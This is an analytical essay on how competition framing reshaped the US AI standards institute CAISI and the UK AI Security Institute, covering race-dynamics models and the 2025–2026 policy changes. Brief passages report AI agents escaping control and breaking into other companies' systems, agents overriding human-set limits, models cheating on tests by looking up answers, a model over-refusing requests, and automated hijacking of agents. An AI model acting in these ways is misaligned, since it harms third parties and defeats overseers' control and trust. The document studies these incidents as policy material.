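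If safety work delays every American model by a week, the country stays one week behind where it would have been, however many models it releases. Slower research is more serious because the loss accumulates. If safety work took enough staff to slow American progress by 10 percent, the country would lose about 1.2 months a year to a rival that kept up its pace, and a four-month lead would be gone in a little over three years. This is the critics' best argument, but it is also the hardest to check because developers rarely disclose how much staff time outside tests take.

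Chinese companies face government checks too. China has required security assessments and filings for generative AI services since 2023. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models cleared the filing process within weeks once officials standardised the paperwork. These checks deal largely with political content, so they may do little to make a model safe, but they still take time, and Chinese companies cannot refuse them.

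### How competition can reduce safety

A delay of a few weeks matters more if developers respond to it by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

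A team's payoff depends on what happens:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe;
- 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI is safe;
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

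*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The table gives the results for an enmity of 0.8.

| | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.125 | 0.75 |
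| Chance of disaster | 87.5% | 25% |
| Other team's payoff if it overtakes | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| Other team's payoff if it accepts defeat | 0.025 | 0.15 |

If a leader with the small lead chose a safety level of 0.5, as it might prefer, the other team could win with a level just under 0.4. That team's payoff would be about 0.4, instead of the 0.1 it would get by accepting defeat. The leader cuts its precautions to remove that incentive. Lower enmity, like a larger lead, lets the leader take more precautions. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader with the small lead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the one with the large lead can choose complete safety.

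In this model, safety work does reduce a team's lead, as the critics say. But the lead also lets the team be careful, so a government that wants safe AI has a reason to protect that lead. The model measures leads in abstract units, and nobody knows whether eight months corresponds to 0.1 or 0.6.

The result depends on several strong assumptions. The model assumes that there is a single prize, that the team with the higher score is certain to win it, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some real precautions also improve the product, such as making an agent ignore malicious instructions. Ordinary competition between AI companies is quite different, since a company that loses one round can release a better AI system a few months later. The model fits best if some future system gives its owner an advantage that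 others cannot undo.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition over AI would lead to catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments added no further safeguards. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, and the survey counted more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, a much lower threshold than the disaster in the race model.

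### Whether publishing the gap makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

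| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 4 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 8% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 23% | 42% |

Whether enmity and the importance of skill are both high or both low, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that does not know where it stands has less to gain from taking risks. When enmity is high and skill matters a great deal, the race is more dangerous if each team knows both teams' capabilities than if it knows only its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and the winner is weak only if both teams are. Two teams that know each other's capability take risks whenever they are close, even if both are very capable. When there is less enmity and skill matters less, the race is more dangerous if each team knows only its own capability.

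If CAISI announced that China was only a few weeks behind, American companies might drop precautions and Chinese ones might make a last effort to overtake them. Announcing a large gap could have the opposite effect. But an institute cannot safely publish only the large gaps, because competitors would soon learn that silence meant a small one. This seems to be an argument against CAISI's capability estimates.

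The conclusion is weaker if the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the certain victory with a probability. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. At *m* = 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. As *m* grows, its chance approaches certainty, as in the earlier model. In the main example by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with high enmity, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners buys too little, and states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

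The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. The Soviet Union publicly showed that it was slightly ahead when it launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own delayed satellite into orbit within four months. In the missile race, by contrast, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted without proof, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A reliable measurement might have prevented some of the American build-up. These cases make the mechanisms plausible, but they do not test the model, because they were chosen to fit it.

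CAISI's decision to publish probably has little practical effect. Epoch AI and other private groups publish similar estimates, so competitors would know roughly where they stood without CAISI. An independent estimate could still correct an exaggerated one, such as DeepSeek's claim that its V4 model was only two months behind. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the executive order, though it released several more that summer. The reasons reported by Hindustan Times concerned control over testing, not fear of speeding up a race.

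### When safer technology leads to more risk

An institute can also reduce how much safety precautions slow developers down, for instance by giving every developer the same free tests. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if each precaution slowed development by half as much, a leader with a lead of 0.1 could maintain a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.125. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that improvements in safety can make a race more dangerous.

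In their model, two states compete over many rounds and gradually learn more about a technology. In each round, a state can wait, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of causing a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that fully masters the technology can win without any risk, so there is a reason to wait. The payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster, and somewhere in between for losing, depending on the enmity between the states.

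Stafford and colleagues worked through an example with fairly low enmity, in which one state starts ahead and the cautious version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. What the states do before either has mastered the technology depends on the risk of the powerful version:

- **Above about 20 percent:** neither state uses the powerful version. If the one behind catches up, both use the cautious version.
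- **Between about 17 and 20 percent:** the states use the powerful version only if they draw level.
- **Below about 17 percent:** both states use the powerful version from the start.

Suppose better engineering cuts the risk of the powerful version from 21 to 16 percent. Two states that have caught up with each other will then switch to it from the cautious version, which raises the risk of each attempt from 5 to 16 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Further improvements reduce the danger, because the states have no riskier version to switch to.

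Better safeguards may lead developers to release AI models more widely. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026, but in June it released Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards. Better safeguards made the wider release possible, and whether the total risk rose or fell depends on how well they work. Customers and defenders also benefit from a release, so this is not a reason to keep safeguards weak. But an institute cannot judge its effect on safety by counting the flaws that developers have fixed.

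The states in the model know how risky each version is, but a real developer may not. A test that reveals an unexpected danger could therefore make the developer more cautious, even though a later repair might make it bolder.

Stafford and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that a larger lead is always safer. A state that is behind may take big risks if it hates to lose and its weaker technology has a good chance of working. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk, so the danger falls. If it minds losing less, or its technology is less likely to work, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites the model for the dangers of closely matched competitors, but the model also shows that catching up can reduce the danger. Keeping China further behind could therefore make the competition either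 safer or more dangerous, depending largely on how the Chinese government regards defeat.

These results also assume that both states consider a disaster worse than losing, that each can see how much the other knows, and that research proceeds at the same pace however much they spend. The calculations describe the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states might do worse. Stafford and colleagues got similar results when they dropped the assumption that a state can master the technology completely, and when they added more competitors.

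### Whether deregulation buys a lasting lead

Abiri attacks the critics' position more directly, using the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a country can turn extra speed into a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and winning adds more security than the country loses by giving up safeguards. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

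Chinese models caught up quickly, which is evidence against a lasting lead. On a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MATH, a test of mathematical problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open research, leaks and the movement of staff between companies. Some historical evidence also suggests that a lead would not last. Hatz describes work by Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project and concluded that even very strict secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind.

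But these figures make the lead look smaller than it is, because easy tests hide differences between models. In May 2026, well after Abiri's figures end, CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task. No American model stays ahead for long, but American developers have kept renewing the lead with new ones. Each week of delay also uses up a larger share of a short lead than of a long one, which strengthens the case against testing.

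Their best reply is that even a few months could be decisive. A 2018 report by the Center for a New American Security, which Abiri discusses, argued that whoever leads in AI first will gain advantages that build on one another until nobody can catch up. This could happen if AI systems did most of the work to improve AI, because the country with the best system would then improve it fastest. The rapid catching-up of 2024 counts against the idea, but people still did most of that work then.

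Abiri's evidence on how rules affect companies comes mainly from other industries. In Britain, a programme that let financial companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent. Companies that completed it received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though they may have been better companies to begin with. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law let the regulator charge companies fees and later reforms followed. That suggests an agency with enough staff and fixed deadlines can work much faster, which would be a reason to give CAISI more than $10 million a year. However, a 9.9-month review would still be longer than the American lead in AI.

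Some of the other evidence is weaker. Abiri presents a survey of investors' views on digital assets, a different market, as early evidence about AI rules. Abiri also cites Cohen and Tubb's review for the claim that environmental rules consistently encourage innovation, although they found that results varied widely. Abiri acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Abiri is probably right that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one, but a badly designed rule could still lose a country its lead.

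The disagreement about security is the hardest to resolve. Abiri argues that a country that races without safeguards gives its adversaries dangerous abilities within months, first for cyberattacks and disinformation and later for biological weapons. It may also eventually build systems that nobody can control. If every country races this way, all of them end up less safe, like the two teams that cut their precautions because each fears the other.

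Critics can answer that American safeguards do not bind Chinese developers. If an open-weight Chinese model will have the same hacking ability as an American one four months later, an American company that holds back gives up its advantage without preventing the danger. But defenders can use those four months to repair their software. Restraint is worth more when the danger comes from a country's own models, as it did when OpenAI lost control of one in July 2026, than when it comes from another country's.

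Abiri's argument both supports and weakens the case for defending CAISI on grounds of competitiveness. If even binding rules do little harm to a country's lead, voluntary tests should do even less, which supports the fifth premise. But if a lead lasts only months and brings little security, protecting it is a poor reason to have an institute.

### Which parts of the dispute are empirical

Governments and developers could settle the question of delay by publishing records they already have. For each model, they could publish when testers received it, when the testers reported their findings, and whether the launch date changed. Developers could add the staff time they spent on outside tests. A few years of such records would show whether testing slows research.

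CAISI and others already measure how quickly rivals catch up. It is harder to tell whether a delay in America helps them. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so a later American release might slow them down too. Researchers could compare how long Chinese developers took to match delayed American models with how long they took to match the rest, but few releases have been delayed so far.

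The race models need a different kind of evidence, because their results depend on how decisive a small lead will be and how much each government would risk to avoid losing. The first is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. Diplomats and intelligence agencies may have some idea of how much a government would risk, but that can change with its leaders.

Even with all of this evidence, people could disagree about how much extra risk of disaster a country should accept for a better chance of staying ahead. An institute can estimate the risk and the lead, but how to weigh one against the other is a political decision, and it also affects people in countries that are not in the race.

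## How the competitive framing changes what an institute does

CAISI still does its original job of testing advanced AI models with their developers' consent. Since 2025, though, officials have narrowed the range of harms it looks for, given it new work on foreign rivals and restricted what it publishes. Critics of the competitiveness argument expected something like this, because an institute that must justify itself by national advantage has little reason to do work that doesn't contribute to it. They are partly right, since rivalry with China accounts for most of CAISI's new work. But security officials imposed the publishing restrictions, and did so a year after competitiveness became the main case for the institute.

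### The six tasks of June 2025

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the earliest institutes as technical government bodies focused on safety. CAISI's founding strategy of May 2024 fits that description. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the strategy had two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute planned to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support other organisations working on it. It also planned to consider risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

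Competition was already part of the case for the institute. When the department released the strategy, then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo said "safety fosters innovation". She also wanted the rules for AI to come from societies that uphold human rights, which is a claim about who should have influence but doesn't call for American dominance.

In his statement of 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd criticism of an institute that had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone. Writing the next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick also promised to keep AI systems secure to national security standards.

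The table compares the strategy with the six tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement and lists two parts of the strategy that the statement left out.

| Work | 2024 strategy | June 2025 statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | For testing models and reducing risks | For measuring and improving security | Kept, but narrower |
| Tests under voluntary agreements | For a wide range of risks | For "demonstrable" national security risks | Kept, but narrower |
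| Work with other federal agencies | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Comparing American and adversaries' AI, and tracking the use of foreign AI | No | Yes | Added |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | No | Yes | Added |
| Opposing burdensome foreign regulation and seeking dominance of standards | No | Yes | Added |
| Reducing risks to individual rights | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Building international coordination on AI safety | Yes | No | Dropped |

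Three of the six tasks were new, and all three concern other countries. CAISI continued some of the work that the statement dropped. For example, it stayed in the international network of institutes, which later used CAISI's draft guide to testing.

The institute's focus had begun to narrow to national security under President Biden. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, and Lutnick's statement describes this role in almost the same words. A month later the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members include the NSA and the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, according to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March.

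However, Biden's memorandum also asked the institute to test whether models could act maliciously on their own, and to write guidance on harms such as harassment and impersonation. Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Requiring risks to be demonstrable is reasonable for a small institute that has to choose its projects, but it makes it harder to justify research on dangers that nobody has yet seen, including some kinds of loss of control.

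In May 2025 the administration was planning to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. Within weeks the administration had dropped "safety" from the name, so the final name probably reflects a late political decision more than a long review of the institute's work.

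### Britain's change of name

Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute four months earlier. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

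Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Neither statement is quite right, because the founding paper of 2023 included biased outputs and loss of trust in institutions among the subjects of the first tests. Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in the department, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, were dealing with bias. The government had moved the subject elsewhere, so the people with the best access to unreleased models no longer had the job of studying it.

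The institute also kept doing other work with no obvious competitive value. Kyle wrote in his letter that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. In July 2025 the institute started a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its researchers also led a study of almost 77,000 people that measured how well chatbots change political opinions. The journal *Science* published the study that December, and anyone in the world can use the results.

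Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that superficial checks in the name of security could lead to AI systems being approved for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluators to stay independent of partnerships with industry. The UK government had announced the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on the use of AI in public services on the same day.

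Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West extended the argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers in fields such as nuclear power must show that a system's risk stays below an agreed level. Khlaaf and West argue that talk of an AI arms race has led people to accept higher risks and replace these established methods with looser ones. A military that adopts unreliable AI to stay ahead may become less secure.

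UK AISI's partnership with Anthropic does not seem to have made the institute lenient. It has since published ways around the safeguards of the best-defended American systems, including Anthropic's, and it does not declare models safe. But its tests still depend on developers' cooperation and are not the kind of safety case that a regulator would demand from a nuclear plant, so the objection to its method remains.

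### The theory of securitisation

Political scientists have a name for what happens when leaders recast an ordinary political issue as a security threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It describes a process with three steps:

1. Somebody with authority claims that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state.
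2. The audience that matters, which may be the public, parliament or other officials, accepts the claim.
3. Leaders use this acceptance to take measures that normal politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or bypassing the usual procedures.

A claim that something is a threat is only an attempt at securitisation if nobody accepts it. The theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, so it can apply whether the danger is real or not. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues in normal politics, where opponents can argue about them. Other scholars later pointed out that securitisation can happen without an emergency, through the routine work of officials and agencies.

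The theory suggests that an AI institute's subject would get more attention and money, officials would become more secretive, and the range of harms the institute covers would shrink. The range would shrink because it depends on what the speaker wants to protect. If that is the state, an AI system that helps an enemy attack the power grid counts as a threat, but one that unfairly rejects job applicants does not.

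The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 fits the theory well. In a letter from the U.S. Senate (2026), five Democrats wrote that the legal power behind it was rarely used and that the security concern had not been disclosed. Lutnick's renaming of CAISI a year earlier fits less well, because it brought no emergency measures and its language was as much about freeing companies as about threats.

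The theory fits commercial competition poorly. Companies in a market economy are supposed to be able to fail, so a loss of market share seldom looks like a threat to anyone's survival. The commercial side of the competitiveness argument also favours openness, because a test cannot reassure foreign customers who never see the result, and other countries cannot adopt a secret standard. The security side favours keeping information from rivals, so a government that defends its institute on both grounds has to choose between them each time the institute wants to publish something.

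### What CAISI studies now

By March 2026, according to NIST's slides, CAISI had five areas of focus: domestic adoption of AI, international conditions that favour American AI, competition between the United States and China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Reducing harm to the public is not listed as a separate aim, although secure deployment would cover some of it.

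Some of CAISI's projects follow directly from these aims. It was planning guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can hurt a developer's business without making anyone less safe, though it can also spread dangerous abilities. CAISI also took part in discussions of what keeps hospitals, schools and banks from adopting AI. It had built a system that automatically searches for ways to hijack AI agents, and used it to compare Chinese and American models.

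The institute's publications changed too. The main items from before June 2025 on NIST's list of the institute's news include joint tests with Britain of two unreleased American models, two drafts of guidance on preventing misuse, and the launch of the international network. Later items cover evaluations of DeepSeek's models, standards for AI agents, the statistics of testing, and help for agencies that buy AI. The list has no final version of the misuse guidance and no further full report on an American model.

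Yet much of the later work would be useful whichever country led in AI. In December 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, CAISI described how models cheat on tests of their ability to act as agents. A model might, for example, look up an answer it was supposed to work out. CAISI's survey of how organisations monitor AI after deployment is at least as useful for dealing with faulty products at home as for competing with China.

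Work on loss of control has also resumed. In the autumn of 2026, CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instructions and undermine the limits people have set. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the steps include stopping the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. NIST also plans broader guidance on AI incidents, which may cover malfunctions as well as attacks, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

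This work suggests that a security agenda need not exclude such risks. The practices came out after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Before that, loss of control might have seemed too speculative for an institute told to study demonstrable risks. An institute that waits for an incident can still produce good guidance, but later than one that looks for the danger in advance.

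CAISI has even reported less on propaganda in Chinese models, a subject that the competitive case favours. In 2025 it published findings on how often these models repeat the Communist Party's positions, as the AI Action Plan had asked. In August 2026, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly left such findings out of its latest evaluations, and asked whether it would test for propaganda in future (Khanna, 2026). A wish to make Chinese models look bad does not easily explain the omission. There may have been a practical reason in the case of Kimi K3, on which CAISI could run only a few cyber tests.

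### The halt to public reports

In early June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the press reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. Cairncross had argued for giving security more weight in evaluating models. Hindustan Times also reported that White House officials had made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

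Testing continued inside the government, but officials disagreed about who should control it. Some complained that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House national security memorandum from the same period named security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

The halt was only partial. Several assessments and guides still appeared:

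- **17 July:** an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, nine days after CAISI (2026) completed it;
- **23 July:** the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, which the two institutes updated on 12 August;
- **17 September:** an assessment of GLM-5.3;
- **Autumn:** the practices for agents that act without instructions.

Journalists who wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research were therefore right about the general trend, but there were exceptions. All three model assessments were of Chinese models. This looks like what critics of the competitive framing fear, which is that an institute will publicize rivals' weaknesses but not those of its own country's products.

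Some of the difference has a less political explanation. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, but American developers give CAISI privileged access under agreements that provide for confidential sharing of results. They might be less open with an institute that published every flaw. CAISI's last full public report on an American model dates from December 2024, so the imbalance predates the halt. But confidentiality does not rule out publication altogether, because UK AISI also depends on voluntary access and regularly publishes results for American models.

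Members of Congress used the competitiveness argument against the secrecy. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his letter, Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and warn companies about unsafe Chinese models. In the headline of the accompanying press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), his office said that publishing would help maintain America's "Competitive Edge".

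The five Democratic senators argued more broadly on 3 August that customers may choose a Chinese model if they cannot predict when the government will restrict an American one. They gave the example of Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's escaped model because a leading American one refused too many requests. They asked the administration to explain its standards for restricting models and CAISI's role in the decisions, and to give companies a way to appeal. In his letter ten days later, Khanna asked why the government had blocked CAISI's reports.

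These letters show that the competitive framing does not by itself lead to secrecy. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a large role and still thought publication was good for American companies. The argument gave the halt's critics in both parties a reason the administration would find hard to dismiss, but regular publication had not resumed by November.

### Priority and independence

Recasting AI as a security matter made it a higher priority for the White House, but other bodies gained more than CAISI did. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the federal government expanded its oversight of advanced AI to an unprecedented degree that month. CAISI had only a marginal part in the main decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's new model days before the government forced it off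 the market, and that the results seem to have had little influence. The main contest over these decisions was among senior officials, business leaders and others with access to the president.

Transformer also compared CAISI with its British counterpart. UK AISI had more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding, even counting a temporary loan that raised CAISI's budget to about $15 million for the year. The theory's prediction of more resources therefore held for UK AISI but hardly at all for CAISI. The companies' own reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publicly credit to it.

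In the autumn, officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a democracy and civil liberties advocacy group, objected that the administration was treating AI safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He said this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and he wanted officials to explain their decisions publicly.

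Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what government testing is for if companies are also supposed to evaluate themselves or hire outside firms. One possible answer is that a government institute doesn't depend on the company for income, whereas a company can limit an outside firm's access or stop using it after a bad report. CAISI has this advantage only as long as it can report findings that embarrass the developer or the White House. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but if CAISI's results stayed secret, outsiders would have little chance of noticing an alteration.

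Britain's experience offers some support to those who hoped the new arrangement would help CAISI. UK AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. The institute has still continued to publish unfavourable results about models from companies it depends on for access.

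An institute can therefore be close to government leaders and still do open research. The important difference between UK AISI and CAISI may be that UK AISI has an official place in the Cabinet Office and publishes under its own name, while CAISI's staff report informally to the White House and have no permanent director to defend them. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders have no record of who asked for what.

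### Separating the framing from the administration

CAISI's tasks changed less than five months after a new president took office, so it is hard to tell how much the competitive framing contributed. Carvao (2025) describes the name change as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. This description fits the administration's policy, but that policy could have caused both the new name and the new tasks.

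CAISI's halt in publishing looks more like the result of one group's victory inside the administration than of the competitive framing in general. From June 2025 to June 2026, CAISI published evaluations, guidelines and research under the same administration and with the same competitive purpose. It stopped when Mythos Preview alarmed officials and Cairncross and his allies gained influence over testing. Similarly, UK AISI adopted the language of security in 2025 without becoming secretive.

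Trump's politics probably explain the dropping of individual rights better than competition does. The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Removing climate change from a voluntary guide does nothing to help America compete with China, and the administration opposed work on these subjects in many other areas of government. The two motives sometimes appeared together. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members of its AI consortium a new agreement that omitted safety and fairness and mentioned both "ideological bias" and economic competitiveness.

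Britain complicates this explanation, because a Labour government with quite different politics also removed bias from its institute's remit. That change could have been an effect of the security framing or a gesture to Washington. Three days before Kyle's speech, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The two countries' decisions are too closely connected to serve as independent evidence.

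The case that competition changed the institute's work is strongest for the added tasks, but events also played a part in those. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, and showed that a Chinese developer could come close to the best American models. A Democratic administration might well have asked the institute to test it too. In 2026 Khanna complained that CAISI published too little about Chinese models, so this work has support in both parties and would probably survive another change of government.

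Defenders of the framing can say that critics are comparing today's CAISI with an institute that could not have lasted. The institute narrowly escaped major cuts in early 2025, according to Axios. When it was renamed, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that its new tasks reflected an understanding that "innovation and security must go hand in hand", as MacKenzie reported. The testing agreements support this view, since CAISI kept its access to unreleased models when it renegotiated them. Chris Fall, who directed CAISI when it signed the May 2026 agreements, still described the work as "in the public interest", according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

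This is a good answer to anyone who would rather have no institute than a competitive one, but it does not justify every change. CAISI could have tested Chinese models and kept a small programme on individual rights. Its supporters have not shown that the administration would then have stopped supporting it, and they cannot easily show this because nobody tried. UK AISI kept its research on political persuasion after it took on a security mission, but it had far more money and a friendlier government.

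A law could protect the CAISI work that contributes less to competitiveness by listing it among the institute's tasks. Members of the House science committee did some of this when they expanded the CAISI bill to include research on explaining how models work. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, and some lawmakers have considered other departments, including Energy, State and War, according to Transformer. These lawmakers worry that the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The Department of War has no such duty, but a move there would give control of CAISI's results to officials with more reason to keep them secret.
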